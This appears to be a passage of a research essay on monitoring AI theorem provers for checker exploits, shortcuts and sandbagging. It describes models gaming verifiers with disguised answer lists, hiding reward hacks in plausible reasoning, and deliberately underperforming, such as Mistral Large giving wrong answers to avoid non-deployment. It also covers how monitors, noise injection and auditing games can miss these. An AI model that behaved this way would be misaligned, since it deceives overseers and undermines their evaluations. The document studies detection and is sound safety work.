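The nearest real example is DeepSeek's 7B model, which exploited a bug rather than a lemma. Its two invalid PutnamBench proofs both used cardinal numbers together with the same search tactic, although one problem was about a matrix of 1s and −1s and the other about counting pairs of polynomials. The published proofs alone revealed this pattern.

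Frequent use of a lemma is by itself weak evidence that something is wrong with it, because good lemmas, such as the triangle inequality in analysis, are useful in many places. A monitor could compare how often the prover uses a lemma with how often people use it in Mathlib. It could also test whether the lemma helps prove a statement known to be false.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found suspicious lemmas in discarded attempts when they examined the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the unsolved problems in Nexus's trial. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that repeated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. In several other cases, the best sketches relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as established results from the literature.

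The agent never finished these proofs, so no finished proof could have shown this. The researchers were trying to understand why Nexus failed, but a safety monitor could look for the same things.

It might not be easy to automate. Nexus already had a language model rank the sketches, with instructions to mark down circular reasoning and any sketch that left the central idea of the proof as a gap. The flawed sketches still ranked highest. The ratings were relative, so this may only mean that the others were worse. But it suggests a monitor needs to judge each attempt on its own as well as against the rest.

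To catch a lemma that repeats the theorem, one could ask a prover for a short proof that the two are equivalent. Someone would still have to interpret the outcome, because mathematicians often make progress by restating a hard problem, and a result that the agent cites without proof may be real but missing from Mathlib.

### Restating the problem

Another way to look for shortcuts is to reword a problem without changing its meaning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, including which ones go east, and the model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

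A simple verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions. A model can pass without finding a rule by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". Some models disguised the list. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, but under it a train goes east if it has any of several specific cars that the model named.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and apply the same answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works because the colours have not changed, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one is a shortcut. This test needs only the model's final answer, not its reasoning.

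The researchers found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, both trained with reinforcement learning using automatic verifiers. They found none in the models without this training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts were in the harder half of the difficulty levels.

These comparisons don't prove that the training caused the shortcuts, since the models differ in other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the simple verifier took shortcuts increasingly often, while the copy trained with the renaming test took almost none. All this evidence comes from one set of puzzles, not from theorem proving.

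A similar test for a theorem prover might swap the order of the hypotheses, or write a < b as b > a, and run the search again. If the prover solves the original every time but never the restated version, its proof may depend on incidental details of the wording. The test should let the prover write a new proof, because a small change, such as renaming a hypothesis, can break a valid list of tactics. It should also repeat both searches several times, since provers can succeed or fail by chance.

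This kind of restatement would not reveal a misformalization, because contradictory hypotheses are still contradictory in a different order. A better test is to translate the informal problem into Lean twice, independently, and check whether the two versions agree. Hubert and colleagues did something similar while training their translation model. They had AlphaProof try to prove, with a small computing budget, that the model's translation was equivalent to an expert's.

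Proving two theorems equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent, even unrelated ones. For example, a prover can show that "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes" by proving each one separately. The faulty theorem about ubiquitous words is equivalent to the corrected one for the same reason. A small budget reduces the risk of such a proof on hard problems, because the prover probably can't prove either version outright.

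Comparing definitions is safer. For the word that alternates a and b forever, 2 is the smallest period under the corrected definition but not under the faulty one. A prover asked to prove that the two definitions always agree would fail, and one asked to disprove this could find the example.

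## What does unusual compute use reveal?

People found the mistake in Erdős problem 124 because the prover Aristotle proved the theorem too easily. A trace monitor could look for unexpectedly easy proofs automatically, since it can measure how much compute a proof took without understanding the proof. It could also look for provers that use a lot of compute on work unrelated to their theorem. Deciding what counts as unusual is hard, because legitimate searches for the same solution can differ in length by a factor of thousands.

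### Measures of effort

The most natural measure depends on the prover, and each can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the theorem.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | Passes down a search tree, each ending with a new state | A better-trained network |
| Samples | Complete proofs that the model writes | A better search method |
| Tokens | Text that the model generates | A habit of writing at length |
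| Checker time | Time that Lean spends on tactics and proofs | Faster software |
| Difficulty gap | Actual difficulty minus predicted difficulty | A poor prediction |

Sample counts can be misleading. Bodla and Yang gave Goedel-Prover-V2-8B 32 samples per problem on PutnamBench, and it solved 18 problems with whole-proof sampling and 26 with their tree search. Both methods were tested on the same problems, so the difference doesn't reflect problem difficulty, and the count of 32 excludes the tree search's critic scores. Checker time can be just as misleading. Hubert and colleagues compiled some of AlphaProof's most-used tactics to C code, which made some of them six times faster, so an identical search would have taken less time.

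The difficulty gap is harder to measure for AlphaProof because its value function predicts the length of the proof's longest branch, not the number of simulations needed to find the proof. A three-tactic proof can take many simulations to find if one tactic requires an unusual idea. A monitor can compare the predicted length with the finished proof's length, but to judge whether the search used unusual compute, it would need a separate prediction of search effort, perhaps based on earlier attempts at similar theorems.

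### A baseline from competition problems

AlphaProof's published results give a rough idea of how much compute a strong prover normally needs. The Olympiad column covers 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two largest compute budgets include test-time training on variants of the problems.

| Average compute per problem | Olympiad | PutnamBench (test set) | miniF2F (test set) |
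|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | 96.3% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% |
| 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% | 97.5% |
| 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% | 99.6% |

On the Olympiad problems, these percentages correspond to about 86, 113, 139 and 150 solutions. Increasing compute 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, adds about 27 solutions. The next increase, 100-fold, adds 26. About 108 problems remain unsolved even at 500 TPU days, so it is common for a search to use a lot of compute without finding a proof.

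Hubert and colleagues calculated the budgets as averages, dividing the total compute by the number of problems. An individual problem in the first row could have taken a few seconds or much longer than two minutes. A monitor would need to know the compute used on each problem.

Fast proofs are also common. The final version of AlphaProof's network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems, or about 77, with 300 simulations, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. A monitor that flagged every proof found within 300 simulations would therefore flag about half of the problems AlphaProof solved at any budget.

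A useful baseline would at least account for the problem's subject. With test-time training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, so a quick proof is more surprising in combinatorics. If the statement came from AlphaProof's automatically translated training set, it is also more likely to be misformalized, because the translations were least reliable in combinatorics.

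### When a hard theorem suddenly becomes easy

A stronger warning sign is a theorem that the same prover has already failed to prove with far more computing. Suppose AlphaProof spends 12 TPU hours and 200,000 simulations on a theorem without finding a proof. A month later, it proves the theorem in 100 simulations. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

Something must differ between the two runs, even if it is only chance. A misstated theorem or a flaw in the checker could explain why a short proof exists, but not why the first search missed it if the statement and the checker were the same both times. An investigator should therefore start by comparing the statements, the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and the checkpoints (saved copies of the network). For example, an update to Mathlib may have added the lemma that the prover needed.

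If that comparison doesn't settle the matter, these checks can help separate the main explanations:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A better checkpoint | Run the old and new checkpoints several times each | Only the new one is fast, and it is also faster on similar theorems |
| Luck | Repeat the second search with different random seeds | Most repeats take far longer |
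| A leaked proof | Search the training data, and try a reworded theorem | The proof is in the data, or the reworded theorem is still hard |
| A misstated theorem | Read the statement, and try to derive False from its hypotheses | The statement is too weak or the hypotheses conflict |
| An exploit | Run Comparator with several current kernels | At least one check rejects the proof |

Checking for an exploit first makes sense because it usually takes minutes and needs only the finished proof. A leak is harder to rule out. Hubert and colleagues excluded all Lean code from the network's initial training data, and they removed documents that closely resembled the test problems before translating the rest into Lean. They acknowledge that the initial data might still have contained solutions in ordinary mathematical language.

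The new checkpoint may be faster for more than one reason. It may have learned an exploit during training, as DeepSeek's 7B model did. In that case, someone who only compared the two checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the prover had simply become better at mathematics.

The prover's value estimates can help show whether it found a new proof through learning or luck. Suppose the proof is a single branch of six tactics. If the old checkpoint gave the theorem a value of −25 and the new one gives it −6, the new network has learned something that lowers its estimate of the theorem's difficulty. If the new value is still −25, the search probably found the proof by luck. An accurate value doesn't show that the learning was legitimate, however, because the network's value estimates are trained on any proof that the checker accepts, including an exploit.

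Luck could explain the late success in this example, because the simulations in a tree search are not independent. Each one depends on the earlier ones, and a bad choice near the start can affect the whole run. Luck would be an unlikely explanation in whole-proof sampling with an unchanged model, where the attempts are independent. If all 200,100 attempts had the same chance of success and exactly one succeeded, the chance that it was among the last 100 would be 100/200,100, or about 1 in 2,000.

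### Heavy-tailed search times

Research on SAT solvers and similar programs shows how badly such a calculation can go wrong. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied backtracking solvers, which make a series of choices and undo them when they lead to a dead end. They made the solvers choose randomly between options that looked equally good and ran them up to 10,000 times on the same problem.

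One problem was to complete an 11 × 11 grid so that every symbol appears once in each row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million. For each problem, the runs used the same solver and differed only in their random choices.

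These run times have a heavy tail, meaning that very long runs are much more common than under a normal distribution. For large x, the probability that a run needs more than x backtracks is approximately

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is between 0 and 2. A smaller α means a heavier tail. For the timetabling problem, Gomes and colleagues estimated α at 0.219. A budget 1,000 times larger then multiplies the share of unfinished runs by 1000^(−0.219), or about 0.22. This would reduce the 20% unfinished after 1,000 backtracks to about 4.4% after a million, close to the 5% they observed. If each backtrack had the same chance of ending the search, practically no run would last even 20,000.

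They suggest this happens because a few choices determine most of the solution. If the solver gets these right early, the remaining choices are easy, but if it gets one wrong, it may explore an enormous part of the search tree that contains no solution.

Heavy tails make the usual alarm thresholds unreliable. A threshold of three standard deviations above the average, for example, is unusable when α is below 2, because the formula gives an infinite standard deviation. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. Gomes and colleagues list eight estimates of α, all below 1. Real searches must end eventually, so the true mean is finite, but the average they measured on the grid problem kept jumping as they added more runs. A fixed limit can also cause false alarms. On the timetabling problem, a limit of a million backtracks would flag 1 in 20 honest runs.

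Percentiles are more dependable. On the grid problem, the median settled quickly while the mean did not. A developer could run a prover many times on the same theorem and flag a search only if its compute use fell outside the range of nearly all the others. That would take a lot of computation for hard theorems. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* mentions a possible shortcut, using machine learning to predict the distribution of run times on a problem the solver has not yet tried.

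Unexpectedly short runs matter even more for the theorem that suddenly became easy. On a logistics planning problem, 70% of runs took more than 100,000 backtracks, but about 2% took 200 or fewer. If every backtrack had the same chance of success, a problem with that 70% figure would have only 0.07% of its runs end so early, so short runs were almost 30 times as common as expected.

Solvers can take advantage of this by restarting, which means abandoning a long run and beginning again with new random choices. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) showed in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* that restarts can eliminate the heavy tail, and *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) notes that most leading SAT solvers now use them. A monitor would have to account for restarts, because a log of only the last run would make a long search look short.

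AlphaProof may behave differently from these solvers. Its search formula keeps sending it back to neglected branches, which should limit the damage from one bad choice. Gomes and colleagues also found no heavy tail for some easy problems, for problems with no solution, or for a solver that improves a complete guess instead of backtracking. AlphaProof's published budgets are averages over many problems, so we can't tell from them how much its search time varies on a single theorem.

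### How early could the model have answered?

Some provers reason in text before they write a proof, and this text allows a more direct test for shortcuts. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes TRACE, a method that measures how early in its reasoning a model could have earned its reward. The researchers tested it on ordinary mathematics and programming problems rather than formal proofs.

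TRACE cuts off a model's reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. For mathematics, it collects five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. It then plots this share against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and the score is the area under the curve. A model that could earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning would score about 0.2. A model that could earn it after 10% would score about 0.9, which suggests that the rest of its reasoning was not needed to reach the answer.

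To test this, Wang and colleagues deliberately added loopholes and trained models until they exploited them:

- In one mathematics test, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number.
- In another, the grader accepted any negative number as correct.
- In one programming test, the prompt contained the solution, with an instruction not to use it and to admit any cheating.
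- In another, the grader accepted any program that contained the word "else".

The models' reasoning often hid what they were doing. Some worked through a problem to a wrong answer, then "corrected" it to match the number before the question. Others solved the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end.

TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared it with a larger language model that read the full reasoning and looked for cheating. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cheating that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect method scores 1. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 on mathematics and the larger model scored about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored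 below 0.1.

Reasoning length changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning to exploit a loophole, so measuring length alone would not have revealed the exploitation. A monitor that only counts tokens could therefore miss a shortcut hidden in a long, plausible proof.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that TRACE can uncover unknown loopholes. They divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model identified the leaked answers, but they had told it in the prompt that cheating cases typically have hints at the start of the question. The result is therefore only weak evidence that TRACE would find a loophole nobody had described.

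### Would TRACE work on a prover?

Developers could apply TRACE most directly to provers that reason first and then write a whole Lean proof. A developer would cut the reasoning short at several points, make the model write the proof immediately each time, and submit each proof to the same checker that provided the reward in training. A stricter checker would reject an exploit and hide the early success that TRACE looks for. Ten cuts with five proofs each would require 50 extra proofs per response, so a developer would probably test only suspicious responses.

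The method would have missed DeepSeek's exploit in the mode where the exploit worked best, because the 7B model wrote no separate reasoning there to cut. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that stopped reasoning in one of the programming tests, and they left that model out of the comparison. AlphaProof's network doesn't reason in text either. The closest equivalent would be to rerun its search with lower limits on the number of simulations, which would again show only how easily the search finds the proof.

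Setting the threshold would also be harder. In the experiments, the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat or fell, so a rise was a good sign of cheating. But honest training greatly reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. A prover that reasons in text might similarly learn to recognise a proof early, which would raise its score without any cheating. The score would also rise if a model wrote the difficult part of the argument directly in Lean, or kept reasoning long after it had found the answer.

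A high TRACE score on a Lean theorem could therefore have many of the same explanations as a proof found in 100 simulations, including a leaked proof and a misstated theorem. TRACE could help a developer choose which proofs to investigate. Using it as a penalty in training would be risky, because Wang and colleagues expect that models would learn to exploit loopholes in ways that show up only at the end of their reasoning.

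### Compute spent away from the goal

A search can also look suspicious because much of its work seems unrelated to the theorem. Much of this work is normal, including failed tactics and test-time training on other statements. During AlphaProof's main training, the software that assigns problems also raises the simulation limit after repeated failures. A large compute total may therefore result from the higher limit rather than anything unusual in the search.

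To tell wasted work from suspicious work, a monitor needs to know what caused each step. Developers of SMT solvers already have a tool for this. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with arithmetic and with rules that apply to every object of some kind. Becker, Müller and Summers, in *The Axiom Profiler*, give the example of a rule that defines the factorial function:

fact(i) = i × fact(i − 1) for every i > 1

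The solver can't apply this rule to every number, so it applies the rule only when an expression of the form fact(…) appears. Applying it to fact(n) produces fact(n − 1), which has the same form, so the solver applies the rule again and produces fact(n − 2). Unless it can prove that the number has fallen to 1 or below, it may continue forever. This is called a matching loop.

Such loops can occur in very small problems. The main example from Becker and colleagues has three rules about arrays and fits on half a page. The solver Z3 applied the rules about 5,000 times, and it stopped only because the researchers had limited how long a chain of applications could become.

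The Axiom Profiler reads Z3's log and draws a graph in which each point is one application of a rule. An arrow from one point to another means that the first application produced something that triggered the second. The user first checks whether the number of applications is suspiciously high and which rules account for most of them. The graph then shows whether one application triggered many others, or whether the same few rules keep triggering one another in a long chain. The user can also inspect individual applications to see why they happened. Becker and colleagues used the tool to find previously unknown matching loops in the test suites of five program verifiers.

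They also warn that a badly behaved search is not always slow. A loop may cause no noticeable delay on one problem but a sudden slowdown on a slightly larger version of it. A monitor that tracked only total compute would miss the loop on the smaller problem, although it would already appear in the log.

The same approach might help with a theorem prover, though the loops that the Axiom Profiler finds come from badly designed rules, not from a prover trying to get around its checker. A graph of an agent's search could link each attempt to the goal or error message that led to it. An innocent loop might appear as one tactic applied repeatedly to ever larger goals. An agent testing the checker might use the same amount of compute but produce many small variations on a strange definition, each following an error message about the previous one.

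AlphaProof's tree already records which tactic led to which state, so its developers would mainly need to add failed tactics and running times. An agent's log is harder to turn into a graph, because an edit may respond to an error from an hour earlier, and the order of events alone doesn't show which error prompted it.

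## Can search traces show that a prover is holding back?

When a prover uses a lot of compute and finds no proof, it has usually tried and failed, but it could also have failed on purpose. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation, which means that the AI system or its developers deliberately make it show meaningfully less ability than it has. A language model might do this if, for example, it had read that a high score would lead to restrictions on its use.

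As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a theorem prover holding back. The experimental evidence comes from language models on other tasks, and claims about what a prover's trace would show are inferences from it.

### Other reasons to fail

A prover can hold back only an ability it has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For a prover, an instruction to check each step would be reasonable, but a prompt containing the key lemma would not.

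A prover that lacks the ability will fail under every reasonable prompt. Poor search settings can also make a capable prover fail, for instance if a time limit cuts off the tactic that would have closed the goal. In that case, the prover should succeed with a longer limit.

Weak training is harder to rule out because it can leave a prover with lasting gaps. According to Hubert and colleagues, the software that assigns AlphaProof's training problems lowers the priority of any problem that stays unsolved after a set number of attempts. AlphaProof may therefore get little practice on a type of problem it can't solve at first, and it doesn't learn from failed attempts. Persistent failure in one area, alongside good results in most others, could then look deliberate.

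### What one unsolved problem reveals

A single failure on a hard problem is almost no evidence of holding back. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. If we treat the problems as equally hard, an honest prover of that strength fails on each one 97.5% of the time, and a prover that always holds back fails every time. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the prover was holding back should raise that estimate to only 1.03% after one failure.

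Multiple-choice tests can give clearer evidence of holding back. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how neuropsychologists use them to detect faked impairments. A person who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as someone guessing, so a person who scores far below that must know the answers and be avoiding them. The method can miss deliberate underperformance in language models, because small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

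This principle doesn't apply directly to proof search, since random guessing proves almost nothing and a score can't fall below zero. Developers could instead show the prover two statements and ask which one is true. A prover that guessed on 100 pairs would average 50 correct answers and have about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer. But a very low score would show only that the prover could tell which statements were true, not that it could prove them.

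### A thousand attempts

Repeated attempts provide more evidence. Suppose a prover writes N independent proofs of a theorem, and each has probability p of passing the checker. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 attempts, the prover has a 90% chance of solving the problem if p is about 0.0023, and a 10% chance if p is about 0.000105. To go from usually solving the problem to usually failing, it must become about 22 times less likely to write a valid proof on each attempt.

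| | 90% chance of solving | 10% chance of solving |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt passes | 0.0023 | 0.000105 |
| Expected valid proofs in 1,000 attempts | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected valid proofs over 100 such problems | 230 | 10 |

The difference is easy to miss on one problem, because even the stronger prover finds no valid proof 10% of the time. Over 100 problems, the difference would be clear. The stronger prover would find about 230 valid proofs and the other about 10, and chance would typically change those totals by only about 15 and 3.

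A full log can also reveal a decline that barely changes the number of solved problems. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, a prover that makes 1,000 attempts will solve the problem more than 99.9% of the time. If the chance per attempt falls to 0.5%, it will still solve the problem 99.3% of the time. Over 100 such problems, the prover would still solve nearly all, but the log would contain about 500 valid proofs instead of 1,000.

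### The need for a baseline

These counts can't show that a prover held back unless the developers know what it could have done. An honest but weaker prover could also produce ten valid proofs in 100,000 attempts. *Propensities Please* (2026) says sandbagging is hard to detect partly because it is measured against a capability that may be unknown.

Developers could use an earlier checkpoint of the same prover as the baseline, but training sometimes makes a model worse at one thing while it improves at another. They could also use a different prover of similar size, but its training would have covered different mathematics.

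It may be better to compare the prover with itself. *Propensities Please* describes an experiment in which a note before each data-analysis question presents the question as part of a fictional test for dangerous capabilities. The note warns that models with very high scores will undergo a procedure that significantly affects their abilities. In the comparison condition, the model sees only the question.

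Developers could give a prover the same 100 theorems with and without such a note, keeping its training and search settings the same. If it solved 90 theorems without the note and 10 with it, lack of ability could not explain the difference. A third condition, with an equally long note about something harmless, would show whether extra text distracts the prover. The comparison would still miss a prover that held back in every condition.

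### Where the probability went

A trace can also show which steps made success less likely. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the prover has a 54.5% chance of choosing each one correctly, so its chance of getting all ten right is about 0.0023. The prover could reduce this to 0.000105 by lowering its chance to about 2.5% on a single step or to 40% on every step. A monitor with a good baseline would easily notice the large drop on a single step, but the ten smaller drops would look much more like the results of a slightly weaker prover.

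Developers first need a winning proof, which could come from a person, another prover or a later run. They can then calculate the probability that the policy gave to each step, even if the prover never tried it. A very low probability would be suspicious if the policy gave the same kind of step a high probability for similar goals. But if two tactics, such as `assumption` and `exact hp`, both close a goal, the policy may give one a low probability because it gives the other a high one. The monitor should therefore add up the probabilities of all the tactics that lead to the same state.

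Another possible sign is a mismatch between the policy and the value. Suppose AlphaProof's network gave a goal a value of −3, which predicts a short proof, but thousands of suggested tactics failed to prove it. The network might then contain information about the goal that its policy was not using. This is plausible because the policy and the value are computed from the same internal representation of the tactic state.

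However, there is a plausible innocent explanation. Hubert and colleagues train the value on human-written proofs from Mathlib and on the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof finds, but not on failed searches, so the network may rate some very hard goals as easy. A monitor would need to know how often the prover normally solves goals with the same rating. To use invented figures, if it usually proved 95% of the goals rated −3 within 300 simulations, but only 20% during one evaluation, the developers should investigate. A network that held back in both its policy and its value might show no disagreement between the two.

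A prover's failures may also cluster in one class of problem. AlphaProof did much worse in combinatorics than in algebra or number theory, so weakness in one subject is not suspicious by itself. It would be stranger if a prover failed on theorems about computer security but solved equally hard theorems that needed the same techniques. The developers could rename the definitions so that the theorems no longer seemed to be about security, and see whether the failures continued.

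### Who controls the search

In AlphaProof, the network suggests tactics and estimates values, but a separate program decides which goals to work on. This makes it harder for the network to steer the search away from a proof.

Suppose the policy gives a dead-end tactic a probability of 0.5 and the winning tactic only 0.01, and the network gives the dead end a value of −12. AlphaProof assigns an untried tactic the value of its parent goal minus a penalty, so suppose the winning tactic starts at −14. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the other settings in the search formula equal 1, the search tries the dead end first. Each visit to the dead end reduces its exploration bonus and increases the bonus for the winning tactic. After about 110 visits, the winning tactic has the higher score, and the search tries it. If its value then rises to −3, the search will choose it much more often than the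 dead end, so the low probability delays the proof but doesn't prevent it.

This works only if the policy suggests the winning tactic at least once. If the policy has a 1% chance of suggesting it in each sample and the program samples 100 tactics at that goal, the program will miss it about 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, the program will miss it 99% of the time. The network could also give a poor value to the goal that the winning tactic produces. The search program therefore limits the network's influence but doesn't remove it.

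AlphaProof's network also has little information it could use to hold back strategically. Its input, the tactic state, contains no instructions or information about an evaluation. Someone could train it to fail on certain theorems, but it seems unlikely to develop this behavior on its own.

A language-model agent that directs its own search has more control, because it reads instructions, chooses what to try and may decide when to stop. It can avoid a promising idea by never writing it down, which leaves no neglected branch for a monitor to find. The monitor might still see from the log that the agent stopped early, rarely used a helpful tool or abandoned a good outline.

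Developers could test the abandoned outlines by giving them to another prover. If that prover quickly completed many of them, the agent had abandoned workable outlines. But the agent might just be a poor judge of which outlines are promising, so the developers would also need to know how often it abandons workable ones when it has no reason to fail.

### Adding noise to the model

Tice and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging by making small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. These changes should normally make a model worse. But if the model is holding back, they may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before they do much damage to its real ability, and its score may rise.

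They tested this on several language models. Some had instructions to answer badly. Others were password-locked, which means that their developers had trained them to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password lets researchers confirm that the ability is still there. For each test, the researchers tried five random sets of changes at many strengths and calculated an improvement ratio

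φ = m / b

where b is the original score and m is the best score with noise. The average ratios for honest models ranged from 1.00 to 1.14, and those for sandbagging models from about 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier that used only these ratios was right about 96% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

In the most realistic test, Mistral Large was told to do its best on school mathematics problems, but it also saw a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved two-thirds of 30 problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 only about once in 190,000 runs, so the noise almost certainly made a difference.

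Mistral Large could also be caught without noise. In one wrong answer, its reasoning included the statement "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." A monitor that read the reasoning would have easily caught this.

The noise test would be harder to use on a prover. The improvement ratio is undefined for theorems the original prover never solves, and a hidden ability would matter most on those theorems. Lean also rejects a proof with a single error, so even light noise could break long proofs. Tice and colleagues also expect the effect may be weaker on harder tasks. The test would take a lot of compute too, since 100 noise strengths, with five random sets of changes at each strength and 1,000 attempts per set, add up to 500,000 proof attempts for a single theorem.

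### An auditing game

A later experiment gave human investigators more time and more methods, and they still did badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. The other three did not hold back, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the investigators.

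A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging. It could compare each model with a small model it knew was honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

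| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

To be counted as right, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that an honest one was. It was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It would have done better by calling every model honest. The rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

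The transcript results are the most relevant to trace monitoring. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, but the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts decided that Baobab's score of 49.9% might be deliberate, because a score so close to half would look neither weak nor strong.

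Whether a model appears to be holding back depends heavily on the baseline, as the model Yew shows. Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the blue team was using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Reading transcripts had worked better in an easier trial game, where it exposed one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had created the trial models from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and one of them sometimes made obviously intentional errors. A prover's failures may be harder to interpret than these transcripts, because most tactics also fail in an honest search.

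After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the sandbagging models. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. This difference was much smaller than most in the earlier experiment and too inconsistent to identify the tasks where a model was sandbagging.

### Training the ability back

The blue team had more success when it trained each model on one correct solution to a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task, but when the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

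Training was better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking task by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain from training probably didn't come from undoing the sandbagging. Training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

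Earlier, Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on tasks that included programming and mathematics. On tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. But training on one task does not reliably restore performance on another. In the auditing game, training on other tasks did not improve Oak's performance on the hacking task, the only one where it held back.

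This method suits provers in one respect, because the checker can confirm that a demonstration is correct. But an open problem has no known proof to use as a demonstration, so developers would have to use proofs of related theorems. A prover that held back selectively might improve on those theorems and still fail on the open problem.

They could also use reinforcement learning, which needs a checker but no demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it often recovered hidden abilities but worked poorly when the locked model almost never produced a good answer, because there was little to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to restore some models they had trained to underperform, but training on correct demonstrations succeeded.

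The probabilities from the repeated-sampling example show why this could happen with a prover. DeepSeek's training used groups of 32 proofs for each theorem, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every proof fails. About 7% of groups will contain a valid proof if each proof has a 0.0023 chance of passing, but only about 0.3% will if the chance is 0.000105. Developers could see from a log of the training attempts how rarely the prover was rewarded, so they would know that a flat score didn't prove it lacked the ability.

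Improvement after extra training does not prove that a prover had been holding back. AlphaProof solved more problems after training on variants of the ones it had missed, and the obvious explanation is that it learned something new.

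## Is the trace a true record of how the proof was found?

Someone who suspects a prover of holding back, or of testing its checker, has to rely on its log. In most logs, a program records the tactics and error messages, and if the prover is a language model, the model writes the plans and explanations. The model's explanations of why it tried each tactic can be false even when the log records every tactic accurately.

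### Who writes each part

| Part of the trace | Author | What it reliably shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, compiled files, errors, running times | The search program and Lean | What the prover submitted and how Lean responded |
| Visit counts | The search program | Where the search spent its effort |
| Probabilities and values | The network computes them and the program copies them | What the network predicted, rightly or wrongly |
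| Plans, comments and reasoning | The language model | What the model wrote |
| Activations (the network's internal numbers) | Usually nobody | Nothing, unless someone recomputes them |

A three-line proof shows the difference between an executed step and a stated reason:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  -- We argue by induction on a.
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

Lean skips the comment and accepts the proof. Anyone can rerun the last line and confirm that it closes the goal. But that line cites a lemma from Lean's library instead of arguing by induction. The log doesn't show whether the model planned an induction and then switched to the lemma, or wrote the comment because textbook proofs often begin that way.

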